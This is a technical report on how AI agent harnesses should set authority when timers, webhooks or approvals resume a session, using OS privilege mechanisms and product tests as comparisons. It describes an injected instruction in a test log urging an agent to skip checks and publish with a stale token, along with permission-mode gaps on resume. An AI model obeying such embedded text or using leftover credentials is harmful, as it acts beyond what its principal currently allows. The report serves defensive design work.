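# What authority an AI agent should hold when an outside event resumes its session

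## How agent sessions stop and wake, and what authority means

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents write and release code, handle invoice disputes and help new employees with their paperwork. A growing number work on one task for days or weeks, but spend most of that time waiting for a timer to run out, a person to reply or another system to send a message. When an agent wakes, something has to decide what it may do, because the event that woke it may call for much less power than it had when it stopped, and the person it works for may have gained or lost rights in the meantime.

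### Agents, harnesses and sessions

A language model turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when software around it, called the harness, can act on its output. The harness builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores its state and enforces permissions. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, exclude the model's weights and the thing the agent works on, such as a codebase, from the harness. Definitions vary. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary elements (a loop, an interface to tools, management of what the model sees, and controls such as limits and checks), while Gertler and colleagues count eight components. The choice of harness also affects performance. On one set of 50 coding tasks, the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

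Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the core loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to take an action such as running a command, searching the web or changing a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. Everything from the user's input to that message is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

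Codex sends the conversation so far with every request, condensed once it grows too long, because the model keeps nothing between requests. A stored record is therefore what makes Thursday's agent the same agent as Monday's. In this report, a session is one continuing piece of agent work with its stored conversation, files and settings, and it may stop and start many times. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word more narrowly, to mean "the append-only log of everything that happened", and separates that log from the harness and the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's code runs. Under either definition, a stopped session is a set of records, and resuming it means continuing from them.

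### Why sessions now last for days

Part of the reason is that models can keep working for longer. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, cites an Anthropic announcement from autumn 2025 that reported more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests. But much of a long session is spent waiting. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, give the example of an agent that onboards a new employee. The agent sends a welcome packet, waits days for signatures, has accounts set up, waits again while a laptop ships, and then sends a schedule for the first day. The process takes two weeks but uses perhaps a few minutes of computation.

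An agent typically waits hours to days for a human approval and minutes to months for a scheduled wake-up, according to *Long-running agents*, documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts such agents. An idle server costs as much as a busy one, so Cloudflare shuts an agent down after about two minutes without activity and rebuilds it from a database when an event arrives. If ten thousand agents are each active 1% of the time, only about a hundred need to be running at any moment.

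For questions of authority, how long an agent runs matters less than which records persist. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an agent as always-on if state from earlier sessions can shape or authorise its next action, whether or not it runs continuously. That state includes permissions, credentials and stored triggers as well as memories. Researchers have given far more attention to memories, and only 72 of the 435 works deal with what entitles a stored item to influence an action.

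### What wakes a session

A waking event is whatever causes a session to resume. Six kinds cover most of what happens in practice:

- A timer. Someone, or the agent itself, stored a schedule earlier, and the time has come. Cloudflare gives the example of a daily check of deadlines at nine in the morning.
- A webhook, which is a web request that an outside service sends when something changes on its side, such as a new proposal to change code on the hosting site GitHub.
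- A finished background job. The agent starts a 20-minute test run, leaves a return address and stops. The result wakes it.
- A human approval, or another reply from a person.
- A message from another agent, for instance a coordinator that hands over part of a task.
- Crash recovery. A machine fails or the host installs a new version, and the system restarts the session although nobody has asked for anything.

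The technical route by which an event arrives does not determine its kind. A finished test run usually arrives as a webhook, and an approval may arrive by email. The kinds also differ in what they are evidence of. An approval shows that a particular person agreed to a particular thing. A timer shows only that somebody once wanted something to happen at that time, and as Ding and colleagues point out, an action authorised last week may no longer be permitted today. A webhook can show that a test failed, but its text may come from anyone who can get text into the service that sent it. Crash recovery is not evidence of what anyone wants.

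### Four operations that share the name "resume"

Engineers use "resume" for at least four different things, and an argument about authority that holds for one can be wrong for another.

Sometimes the harness continues a paused action. The session stopped mid-turn with one tool call pending, generally because that call needed a person's approval. Osmani describes systems that keep the reasoning, the tool history and the pending action for hours until the person answers. The approver can see the action, so the answer applies to that specific action.

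An idle session has no such object. Its last turn has ended, so the event starts a new one, in which the model receives a new message along with the old conversation and decides what to do. OpenAI's *Automations* describes this as a "thread automation", a recurring wake-up call inside an existing conversation. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes the event-driven version, in which a continuous integration service (the server that runs a project's tests) pushes a failure into the session. If the harness treated an old approval as blanket consent here, that approval would cover actions nobody had proposed when the person gave it.

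Reloading a session from disk is a technical step in which a new process replaces the old one and reads the session's records. In Anthropic's hosted service, a new harness fetches the event log and continues from the last entry. On Cloudflare's platform, a restart preserves saved data and schedules but loses variables in memory and open network requests. A reload introduces no new request, but it often comes just before one of the other operations, as when an approval arrives for an agent that the host shut down the day before.

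Lastly, an event may start a new session. A "routine" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a saved prompt together with code repositories and connections to other services. A schedule, a call from another program or a GitHub event can trigger a routine, and each run creates a new session with no earlier conversation to inherit. The new session still runs on a configuration that somebody wrote and authorised earlier, so the age of that decision matters here too.

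### Ana's week

On Monday Ana, a software developer, asks an agent to upgrade a library and release it when the tests pass. When the harness prompts her, she approves two kinds of command: running the tests and pushing changed code to one branch of the repository. The agent also holds a release token, valid for seven days, which the package registry accepts as proof of the right to publish. The agent makes its changes, pushes them, starts the tests and stops.

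On Wednesday Ana moves to another team and loses her right to release the library. Nobody cancels the token.

On Thursday a test fails, and a genuine webhook reports the failure to the agent's session. But the attached test log includes a stranger's request that the agent skip the check and release. In the terms above, the webhook adds a turn to an idle session, probably after a reload from disk.

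### The three parts of authority

Authority here means what an agent can actually do at a given moment with its instructions, permissions and credentials. It normally derives from a principal, the person, organisation or program on whose behalf the agent acts and whose rights it uses. Here the principal is Ana, though her employer also has a say. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a hierarchy running from human users, through the organisation that deploys the agent, down to sub-agents and tools. Under it, every action should stay within what a human delegated, and the organisation may forbid what a user requests.

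The instruction level is how much weight the model gives a piece of text. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this depends on the role under which the harness presents the text, which is meant to reflect how much the system's designer trusts the source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. Under that rule, Ana's request still counts as a user's instruction on Thursday, while the stranger's request in the log has no authority.

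This protection is weaker than it looks, first because the application assigns the roles and can assign them badly. In Saboo and Dong's sample code, a webhook wakes the agent with a message in the user role, although no user has typed anything. If a harness pasted Ana's test log unquoted into such a message, the stranger's sentence would have the same rank as her own. Second, the ranking describes how models are intended to behave, and they may not always do so. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it does not claim that its models already follow the document perfectly. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) adds that no message is inherently an instruction or inherently data, since the same email may be material for a summary in one context and imply a directive in another. A test log is similarly ambiguous, because an agent that repairs a failed test has to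 let the log guide its work, up to a point.

The harness enforces permissions, which are rules that decide whether an action runs, is refused or needs a person's approval. A permission mode is a session-wide setting that determines which kinds of action run without asking, and a grant is a stored approval that lets later matching actions through. Ana's session holds two grants, and neither covers the release, so whether the release command would run without asking depends on the mode. Gertler and colleagues stress the difference between these rules and written guidance. A line in a project file that forbids untested releases makes the model less likely to attempt one, while a harness rule blocks the command whatever the model produces.

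A credential is a token or key that an outside service accepts as proof of the right to act, and it may be stored separately from both the conversation and the permission rules. In Anthropic's hosted service, access tokens for outside tools stay in a vault, and a separate proxy fetches them when the agent makes a call. The harness never handles them. An administrator could therefore revoke Ana's token without leaving a trace in the session. In her case, however, her right to act ends but the token keeps working, and nothing in the session shows the change.

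| | Instructions | Permissions | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ana's request to release once the tests pass | Grants for the test command and for pushes to one branch | Release token, good for seven days |
| Wednesday | No change | No change | Token still works, though Ana may no longer release |
| Thursday | A failure report arrives, with a stranger's request in the log | Same grants; the mode depends on how the harness resumes | Token still works |

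Permissions can change while the conversation stays the same. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), resuming from the terminal does not restore the mode that skips permission checks. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found in its tests that scheduled tasks can persist even though the permission mode does not. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines grants that stay the same while the circumstances that made them harmless change. Even a deliberate change in permissions takes an extra step to keep the prompt up to date. Bolin explains that when a user switches approval mode in the middle of a conversation, Codex adds a new message to inform the model, because the earlier description of the rules is still in the prompt.

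The danger on Thursday comes from the parts acting together. The stranger has no token or grant, only text in a log. But if the model follows that text and the harness lets the release command run, the registry will accept the token. Gertler and colleagues describe a similar reported vulnerability in the code editor Cursor, where text from outside users passed through the same workflow as trusted commands and could take effect on a database with the agent's authority.

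What may Ana's agent do now? There are three main answers:

- It may do what it could do on Monday, including a release once the tests pass, because this is the same session at work on the same request.
- It may do what this event permits, and the report of a failed test permits an inspection and a repair but no release.
- It may do what the harness can establish today, after checking Ana's present rights, whether her approvals still fit and whether the token should still count.

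## How operating systems set privilege when work is interrupted and resumed

Designers of processors and operating systems had to decide what resumed work may do long before there were AI agents. A computer interrupts its running program many times a second, for instance because a network packet has arrived or a timer has run out. It briefly runs other code, often with far more privilege, and then returns to the program, which continues with the privileges it had before. The processor and the kernel share this work. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, devices and all other programs.

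*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) maps this arrangement onto agents, with the model as an untrusted user, the harness as the kernel and the harness's timers as the scheduler. This comparison alone doesn't establish that each rule applies to agents. The rules are also less uniform than it suggests, because operating systems check some rights every time a program uses them and others only once.

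### Rings and gates

Much of the vocabulary comes from Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT developed with industrial partners in the 1960s and 1970s. Its users answered to different authorities but worked on one machine, and they wanted to share some programs and data without exposing the rest.

*A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes processor circuits that enforce nested privilege levels called rings. Each process (a running program with its own memory) has a fixed number of rings. Ring 0 has the most access, and each ring has all the access of the rings numbered above it. The Multics operating system had eight rings. The processor keeps the number of the current ring in a register, a small store inside the processor. Whenever the program refers to a segment of memory, the processor compares that number with the limits set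 for the segment.

A program may move to a higher-numbered ring at any time, because doing so only gives up access. Moving to a lower-numbered ring gains access, and the processor permits it only when the program jumps to a gate, an entry point fixed in advance in the more privileged code. The program can choose to enter the gate, but the privileged code then controls what happens.

Gates alone are not enough, because the caller of the privileged code may be hostile. The caller could supply a false location for the stack, the area of memory where a procedure keeps its working data, so the processor calculates the location from the ring number instead. The caller could also misstate its own ring to get control back in a more privileged one, so the processor records the caller's ring at the time of the call and returns to that ring.

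A subtler trick is for the caller to pass privileged code the address of data that the caller may not read, so that the privileged code reads it instead. To prevent this, the hardware finds the highest-numbered ring that could have influenced the address and checks the access as if the program were running in that ring. For example, if code in ring 1 follows a pointer stored in a segment that ring 5 can write, the processor cautiously allows only the access that ring 5 has, even if ring 5 never wrote the pointer. This is an early use of provenance, the record of where data came from, to limit authority.

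### An x86 interrupt, step by step

The x86 processors found in most PCs and servers have four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3. Linux runs the kernel at level 0 and ordinary programs at level 3. In its manual for system programmers, Intel (2023) documents what happens at an interrupt, such as a signal from a network card while an ordinary program is running.

1. The processor stops at the boundary between two instructions. Its current privilege level is 3.
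2. The interrupt arrives with a number between 0 and 255. The processor uses the number to look up an entry in the interrupt descriptor table, which the operating system filled in when it started. Only code at level 0 can make the processor use a different table.
3. The entry, again called a gate, has a privilege level of its own. If a program caused the interrupt with a software instruction, the processor checks that the program is at least as privileged as the gate requires. For a hardware interrupt it skips this check.
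4. The gate points to the handler, the code that deals with this kind of event. The level at which the handler runs comes from the segment of memory that holds its code. Here that level is 0.
5. Because the level has changed, the processor switches to a new stack. It takes the location from a structure that the operating system maintains, and not from the interrupted program.
6. On the new stack the processor saves the program's old stack location, its status flags, its code segment (which includes its privilege level) and the address of its next instruction. The handler saves any other registers it needs.
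7. When the handler has finished, it executes a return instruction called IRET, which reloads the saved values. IRET can return to the same level or a less privileged one. An attempt to return to a more privileged level causes a fault.

The check in step 3 exists because an ordinary program could otherwise imitate a disk or a memory fault and start critical kernel code whenever it chose. According to an O'Reilly book on the Linux kernel, Linux keeps ordinary programs from using the gates for hardware interrupts and lets them use only a few others, including number 128, through which programs traditionally requested kernel services. A program that happens to be running when the packet arrives did not request the hardware interrupt, so its privilege level doesn't indicate whether the handler should start. Intel's old 80286 processor already ignored the program's level for external interrupts,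 according to its manual, which ManualsOnline hosts.

A hardware interrupt therefore supplies no code or privilege, only a number that selects one of the handlers the operating system installed beforehand. The number does not prove what kind of event occurred. Intel describes an external interrupt that arrives with number 14, which belongs to page faults (a program's use of memory that is missing or off limits). The processor starts the page-fault handler although no page fault has occurred, and the handler may go wrong because data it expects is not on the stack.

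System designers usually run handlers at level 0, however little power the event requires, because the processor will not run a handler at a less privileged level than the code it interrupts, and nobody can predict which code that will be. Intel also describes handlers that run at the interrupted program's own level, but these are useful only if they can manage with data on the stack or data that ordinary programs can also access. Most handlers therefore have more power than their task needs, and what protects the system is that they are short, fixed and written by the kernel's developers.

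Where the program continues depends on the kind of event. After an interrupt, it continues with the next instruction. After a fault, it repeats the instruction that failed. For example, if a program touches a page of memory that the kernel has moved to disk, the kernel loads the page and the processor runs the instruction again, including the check on whether the program may use that page.

### What a context switch restores

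After handling an interrupt, the kernel can run a different program from the one that was interrupted. This is a context switch: the kernel saves the first program's state and restores that of another program, which may have been waiting for anywhere from a millisecond to a month. The restored registers contain the values that program was working on and the address of its next instruction. The kernel also switches to that program's memory map.

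The kernel keeps the program's identity in its own record of the process, not in those registers. This record includes the user ID, group memberships and any special privileges, and the processor prevents code in user mode from reading or writing the memory that holds it. Whatever values a program puts in its registers, it still belongs to the same user after the next switch. To change its identity, it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, which decides whether to allow the change. Multics had the same arrangement. Schroeder and Saltzer write that it created a process when a user logged in and attached the user's name to it, and that this process was the user's only means of reaching stored information.

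Storing a process's identity in the kernel prevents forgery but does not keep the identity up to date. Linux normally sets group memberships at login, and the processes a user then starts inherit them. If an administrator removes Ana from a group on Wednesday, the programs she started on Monday keep that membership until they end.

### Who may wake whom

One process can wake or interrupt another by sending it a signal, a short numbered notice that the kernel delivers. Some signals end the target, some stop it, and one, SIGCONT, makes a stopped process continue. The kernel holds the identities of both the sender and the target, so it can compare them without relying on information supplied by the sender.

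According to the Linux manual page for the *kill* call, as published by Arch Linux, a process that sends a signal to another must either have a special privilege or match the target's user ID. Each process has several user IDs. The real ID records who started it, the effective ID determines whose rights it uses now, and the saved ID is one it can switch back to. The kernel compares the sender's real or effective ID with the target's real or saved ID, so a user can stop a program she started even while it is using the administrator's rights. A sender can also test whether it has permission by sending signal 0, which makes the kernel run the checks without delivering a signal.

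The rule for SIGCONT is looser. A process can send it to any process in the same session, which in Unix means a group of processes that usually started from one login or terminal window. (This differs from the agent sessions discussed elsewhere.) The exception exists so that a user's command shell can restart a job she paused, even if the job has switched to another user ID.

The exception is also fairly safe. The *kill* call passes only a number, and the target continues its own code under its own identity, so neither side gains rights. The sender does gain some control over timing, however. An attacker who can pause a privileged program between checking a file and using it may be able to replace the file and then let the program continue.

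### Why the kernel does not trust a signal frame

A program can install its own handler for most signals. To run a handler, the kernel interrupts the program and saves its registers in a block of data called a signal frame. When the handler finishes, the program makes a system call named *sigreturn*, and the kernel reloads the registers from the frame. The sequence resembles a hardware interrupt, except that the kernel puts the frame on the program's own stack, where the program can change it.

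One of the saved registers includes the privilege level. If the kernel reloaded the frame unchanged, a program could set that level to 0 and resume with the kernel's privilege. The rule that IRET cannot raise privilege would not prevent this, because the kernel is already at level 0 when it executes the return, and a return from level 0 to level 0 is legal. Linux on x86 therefore forces the level to 3 whatever the frame contains, and accepts changes only to the status flags that an ordinary program may set. The frame has no field for the user ID.

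Even so, an attacker who can write to a program's stack can forge a frame and make the program resume at a different place with different data. The program gains no new rights, but its existing rights may be enough to do harm. The kernel's corrections protect the boundary between the program and the kernel, but they don't verify that the program is continuing its earlier work.

Newer Intel processors address a similar problem with a shadow stack, a second record of return addresses in memory that ordinary write instructions cannot change. When a handler returns to code at its own level, or at any level more privileged than 3, the processor compares the address on the normal stack with the protected copy and raises an exception if they differ. It does not compare them when the kernel returns from an interrupt to an ordinary program. In that case, the saved address was on the kernel's stack,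 where the program could not access it.

### Open files and complete mediation

Complete mediation is the principle that a system checks every access to every object against current rights. It comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a later survey by the Multics researchers Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), who were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

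Unix normally checks a file's permissions only when a program opens the file. The kernel compares the process's identity with the permissions and, if they allow the access, returns a file descriptor, a small number that refers to an entry in a table inside the kernel. The program uses this number for all later reads and writes, and each time the kernel checks only that the program opened the file for that kind of access. If the owner withdraws everyone else's access at noon, a program that opened the file at eleven can go on reading it, even a month later if the program is still running.

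In the glossary of their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish list-oriented systems, in which each object has a list of the principals who may use it, from ticket-oriented ones, in which each principal holds unforgeable tickets for particular objects. A ticket counts as "incontestable proof" that the holder is authorised. File permissions are a kind of list and a descriptor works like a ticket, so opening a file converts one into the other. The owner revokes access by changing the list, but the kernel does not check the list again for files that are already open. Ana's release token is also a ticket, which is why the package registry would still accept it on Thursday.

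Unix checks permission when a program opens a file, not at every write, partly for speed and partly for security. A server program can start with the administrator's rights, open the one protected log file it needs, and then switch permanently to an ordinary user ID while keeping the file's descriptor. If the kernel checked the server's current identity at every write, the server would have to keep more rights for longer. Checking once can therefore reduce the total authority in a system, provided that the descriptor grants only narrow access and the program keeps it by design, not because nobody thought to close it.

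In Multics, by contrast, when a process attached a segment of stored data to its memory, the supervisor (roughly the kernel) looked up the user's name in the segment's access list and copied the resulting rights into a descriptor for that segment. The processor then checked the descriptor on every reference. Schroeder and Saltzer expected a change to the descriptor to take effect immediately, although they thought such changes would seldom be necessary. But people recorded permissions in the access list, and a change there could affect running processes only after it was copied to their descriptors.

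Modern processors have a version of the same problem. The kernel records the access rights for each page of memory in tables, and the processor checks those rights whenever a program uses the page. To save time, the processor may check a cached copy instead. Intel warns that after the kernel changes a page's rights, the processor might not apply the change to the next access. The kernel has to clear the old copy explicitly. Until it does, the processor still checks every access, but possibly against outdated rights.

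SELinux, an optional access-control system for Linux, compromises between checking everything again and never checking again. It checks permission when a program opens a file and stores the result. On later reads and writes, it repeats the full check only if something relevant has changed, such as the policy or the security label of the file or process. This comes close to complete mediation with much less overhead, but it works only because the kernel can detect all of those changes, and a change in a company's staff directory would not trigger a new check.

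### Queued work and the identity of its requester

In the cases so far, the process that requested an action also carried it out. Often, though, a program leaves a request in a queue and something else performs it later. Linux 5.1 introduced an interface called io_uring that works this way. A program queues its requests, and the kernel can pass any that would take a while to a worker thread so that the program can continue with other work.

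Workers are part of the kernel and have the administrator's identity by default. In early versions of io_uring, they kept that identity while carrying out requests from ordinary users. NIST's *CVE-2019-19241 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the example of an attacker adding a network address to the machine without permission. The attacker made an ordinary request to send a message. But some messages on Linux tell the kernel to change the network settings, and the kernel checks who sent them to decide whether to make the change. When a worker sent one, the sender appeared to be the administrator.

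The flaw affected kernels before version 5.4.2. According to NIST, a worker only "sometimes" performed these requests, so the same request from the same user could run with either the user's authority or the administrator's, depending on whether the kernel handed it to a worker. The designers had unintentionally given queued requests more power by moving the work without the user's identity.

In *io_uring*, a set of kernel patches, Axboe (2019) made the workers take on the identity of the original process. His message also mentions that, in an older interface for delayed work, a request to save a file's contents to disk failed on some file systems because the worker had lost the requester's identity. Losing the identity can therefore cause a refused request as well as excess power, which is a reason to apply the fix to all requests, as Axboe did, and not only to those that look dangerous.

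That still left open which identity to use if the requester's identity had changed. The original report of the flaw, which Exploit-DB reproduces, proposed installing the caller's identity permanently in the workers. It noted that a program that later gave up its privileges could not safely keep using the same queue, because the workers would still have the old privileges, but it considered this probably a minor problem.

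Later versions record identity at different moments. A change by Axboe in *io-wq*, the part of the kernel that manages these workers, captures the identity the process has when a request leaves it. If the program has dropped its privileges by then, the request goes without them. Axboe also mentions an option for a program to register an identity beforehand for its requests to use. But io_uring also has a mode in which a kernel thread watches the queue and picks up requests without any call from the program. Metzmacher (2021), in *io_uring*, specified that this thread uses the identity the program had when it set up the queue. In this mode, a program that has since given up its privileges can apparently still submit work under its earlier identity, unless it closes the queue or names another identity.

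Linux uses identity to check permissions and also to keep an audit record of which login each action goes back to. The first fix did not cover the audit record. In October 2020, *io-wq* (Axboe, 2020) made the workers inherit the original process's login and audit session too. The workers clear both after each piece of work so that the next requester's actions are not recorded under the wrong login.

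Even with these fixes, the worker handles a queued request under an identity captured earlier, and the kernel checks that identity against the permissions of the file or device at the time the worker acts. A request to open a file therefore fails if the file's owner withdraws access while it is waiting, but it may still succeed using a privilege the requester has since given up.

### Memory images on disk

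Everything described so far depends on keeping the kernel's memory out of reach, and hibernation breaks that condition. A computer that hibernates writes the contents of its memory to disk and switches off. At the next start, the kernel loads this image and continues. The image contains the kernel's records, including user IDs, tables of open files and any encryption keys in use. While the machine is running, the processor keeps ordinary programs away from this data. Once it is on disk, anyone who can read the disk can look for the keys, and anyone who can write to it could change a user ID or the kernel's code. The machine would then resume with those changes in place.

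Linux 5.4 added kernel lockdown, which is meant to stop even an administrator from tampering with the running kernel. Many systems enable it together with Secure Boot, which lets a computer start only software with a valid signature. According to the manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)*, lockdown forbids unencrypted hibernation because the saved memory image is stored on a medium that others can access. Secure Boot would not detect a change to that image, because the signature covers the kernel as its developers built it, not the memory contents saved at hibernation.

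In practice the ban is broader than the manual's wording. Neuschäfer (2022), in *kernel_lockdown(7): Rule about "unencrypted hibernation" is unclear*, reported that hibernation failed on a computer whose swap area, where Linux stores the hibernation image, was on an encrypted volume. Common disk encryption hides data but does not prove that nobody has altered it, so to resume safely, a kernel would still need to verify that the image is the one it wrote.

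This precaution deprives users of a useful feature. In an Ubuntu forum discussion, *Hibernation deliberately turned off under Secure Boot*, one participant argues that the real danger is a disk-encryption key ending up on an unencrypted part of the disk, and that Linux should at least let people choose to hibernate, perhaps with a warning. If secrecy were the only concern, encrypting the disk would be enough and the ban would go too far. The ban makes more sense as protection against an altered hibernation image, because the person who chooses to take the risk may be the administrator whom lockdown is supposed to restrain.

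### The rules these cases yield

Operating systems follow more than one policy on when to check rights. Most of the mechanisms above combine something fixed earlier with something checked at the time of use.

| Mechanism | Fixed earlier | Checked at the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware interrupt | The table of handlers and the level of each | Whether the handler's level is permitted |
| Signal | The user IDs of both processes | Whether those IDs match, each time a process sends one |
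| Multics segment | The user's rights under the access list, when the process attaches the segment | Ring and type of access, at every reference |
| Open file on Linux | The user's right to the file, when the program opens it | Only whether the descriptor allows reading or writing |
| Page of memory on x86 | Possibly a cached copy of the page's access rights | The type of access, at every reference |
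| io_uring request | The requester's identity, at setup or when the request leaves the process | The target's current permissions |

With that qualification, the cases support eight rules:

- An event selects a handler that the operating system chose in advance. The handler's level does not come from the event.
- Extra privilege lasts only as long as the handler runs, and returning from it never raises privilege.
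- A program's identity stays in memory that the program cannot write. Saved state that the program could have changed may restore its work but not its privilege.
- Where less privileged code could have influenced an address, the access gets no more rights than that code has.
- Permission to wake a process is separate from permission to use its rights, and it can be easier to obtain.
- Queued work runs under the identity of whoever requested it, and the worker gives that identity up afterwards.
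- A system should not resume from a stored image that others could have altered unless it can detect the change.
- A right that the system checks only once survives revocation until someone closes the descriptor, clears the cache or cancels the ticket. The system's designers have to decide who will do that and when.

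## What agent frameworks do when a session resumes

An operating system keeps every program's identity in kernel memory and applies it whenever the program runs. Agent products have no common rule for resuming a session. They differ in which state they restore, whether they restore the permission mode, whose credentials the agent uses, how the waking message reaches the model, and whether anyone has to approve again. Even within one product, these behaviors can depend on the command or event that resumes the session.

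### Claude Code in a terminal

According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, Claude Code restores the conversation with its tool calls and results, the model in use, any active goal and most unexpired scheduled tasks when a session resumes. If Claude Code had condensed the conversation, the model gets the latest summary and the messages that the summary doesn't cover.

Claude Code does not rerun a tool call interrupted by a crash. It adds a note about unfinished background work to the transcript, but the model reads the note only when the user sends the next prompt. A processor, by contrast, reruns an instruction that caused a page fault. This is safe because the instruction had not taken effect, whereas an interrupted tool call may already have sent an email or published a package.

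A resumed session's permissions are set at different times. Claude Code reads its standard settings files at every launch, so a rule that Ana adds to them on Wednesday applies when the session resumes on Thursday. But if she named an extra settings file on Monday's command line, she has to name it again, or any rule it contained, such as one against releases, will no longer apply. If she started the session as a named agent with restricted tools, the restrictions remain only if Claude Code can still find the agent's definition. Otherwise, Claude Code shows a warning and resumes the session with the default tools, which can include tools the session didn't have before.

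The permission mode depends on how the session resumes. Suppose Ana's session ended in Accept edits mode, which lets the agent change files without asking:

- If she resumes it from the terminal by its name or ID, it returns in Accept edits mode.
- If she picks it from the list that Claude Code shows at launch, it starts in the mode a new session would have.
- If a script resumes it in a non-interactive run, it starts in the mode a new run of that type would have.
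- If she switches to it from inside another session, it takes on that session's mode.

When Claude Code reloads a session from its transcript, it never restores bypass mode, the least restrictive mode, which skips permission checks. The user can switch it on again at launch or make it the default. Most ways of resuming a session do restore plan mode, the most restrictive mode, in which the agent has to present a plan for approval before it makes changes.

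Dropping the old mode can increase the agent's authority, because the new mode may be looser. Anthropic explains that a new session takes its mode from a command-line option if there is one, then from a settings file, and otherwise from the built-in default. If Ana switched to Manual mode on Monday to approve actions herself, but her settings file makes Accept edits the default, Thursday's session starts in Accept edits. Claude Code ignores a project's own settings files if they set bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't switch off the checks this way.

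Bypass mode does return in one situation. According to Anthropic, a background session that a user starts in bypass mode stays in that mode when its supervisor, the process that manages it, restarts it. A session that restarts automatically can therefore have more power than one that its owner deliberately reopens. This makes some sense if the restart just continues a run that the owner launched without checks. But the restart is no evidence that anyone still wants the session to run in the riskiest mode.

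### Docker's agent keeps the stored mode

Docker made the opposite choice for its own agent. Docker's *Permissions* describes four safety modes, which apply when no specific rule covers a tool call. "Strict" asks the user before every call. "Balanced" runs calls that the harness classifies as safe and asks about the rest. "Restricted", intended for unattended use, runs the safe calls and refuses the rest. "Autonomous" runs every call.

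Docker resumes a session in its stored mode unless the user chooses another with a command-line option for that run. It never reapplies the defaults. If Ana left a session in autonomous mode on Monday and made strict her default on Wednesday, the session would still be autonomous when she resumed it on Thursday.

Docker has this rule because the author of an agent's configuration can also set a default mode, and the configuration may come from a stranger's web address. Docker ranks the user's own choices above the author's. Since it ignores defaults at resume, an author can't make a session already under way autonomous by changing the default. The rule also keeps the user's own choice in force after it becomes outdated.

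Docker's harness merges the user's permission rules with the agent's when it starts, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any mode. So a new rule against release commands would presumably apply to an old session after a restart, even if the session returned in autonomous mode. Docker cautions that these controls are not a security boundary for untrusted agents, and recommends a sandbox for those.

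### What came back in tests of three agents

Codex also has separate controls for what an action can reach and when the agent has to ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes these as a sandbox, which the operating system enforces, and an approval policy. According to OpenAI, *codex resume* continues an earlier interactive session by its ID or reopens the latest one. The evidence on whether resuming restores the old permission mode is experimental.

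*Ring-0 by Default* tested Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Google's Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run took place in a fresh container with no route to the internet. A local relay connected all three products to the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so the model could not explain differences between them.

A run had up to three stages: write a file, resume the session and read the file back. In scripted runs, a program replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls, which shows what a harness blocks regardless of what a model would choose. In other runs the real model decided what to do, and the researchers repeated each of those tests five times. They judged the results from the container's processes, files and saved session records because a tool's output can be wrong, as when one tool printed "deleted" after the harness had refused the command.

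All three products loaded the saved conversation into the model's input without checking who had written it. The paper reports that the permission mode was not restored in three out of three cases, apparently one for each product. In Claude Code, a scheduled task also survived the resume but did not run within 200 seconds. The test method may explain this, since Claude Code runs such tasks only while it is open and idle, according to Anthropic, and a non-interactive run normally ends when its work is done.

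Before running any tests, the researchers compared agents with operating systems using documentation, source code and earlier research, and their entry for resuming a session read "permissions restored". After the tests, they corrected this to say that the content and schedules load but the mode does not. Of the 25 mechanisms they tested, seven needed a more precise description like this one and two received a different verdict.

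But the original entry was partly right, at least for Claude Code. The researchers ran every test headless, giving each task on the command line with no interactive interface. According to Anthropic, a non-interactive run starts with a fresh mode, while resuming by name in a terminal generally restores the old one. The experiment therefore confirms the documented behaviour for scripts but doesn't test what happens when Ana reopens the session herself. It also doesn't settle how Codex and Gemini CLI behave when resumed interactively.

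The researchers also did not test plan mode, the only mode that Claude Code can restore in a non-interactive run. They tested the default, edit-accepting and bypass modes, with one model and fixed product versions, and they expect some results to change as the products do. They note that five successes in five runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, so they report only that they saw no exception.

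In the same experiments, sub-agents inherited permissions from the running session that started them, although a resumed session did not inherit the permissions it had before it stopped. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

The agent also keeps its credentials when the mode is lost. *Ring-0 by Default* reports that all three products run with the full authority of the user's account on the machine and keep credentials in environment variables and configuration files. If Ana's release token is in one of those places, Thursday's agent can reach it whichever mode it starts in. At most, a stricter mode might make the harness ask before running the release command.

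### Messages that reach an open session

Outside events can enter a session that is still open directly, without a reload. In Claude Code, they arrive through a channel, a small local server that passes on messages from sources such as a chat service or the system that runs a project's tests. Anthropic explains that the harness puts each message inside a tag that names the channel. The harness takes the name from its own configuration, so the sender can't choose it.

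The tag identifies the channel but not necessarily the person who sent the message. Whoever builds the channel has to check the sender, and Anthropic warns that without this check, anyone who can reach the server can put text in front of the model. It advises checking the individual rather than the chat room, because otherwise any member of an approved group could send instructions to the session. The message carries no permission mode of its own, so the agent responds under the session's current mode.

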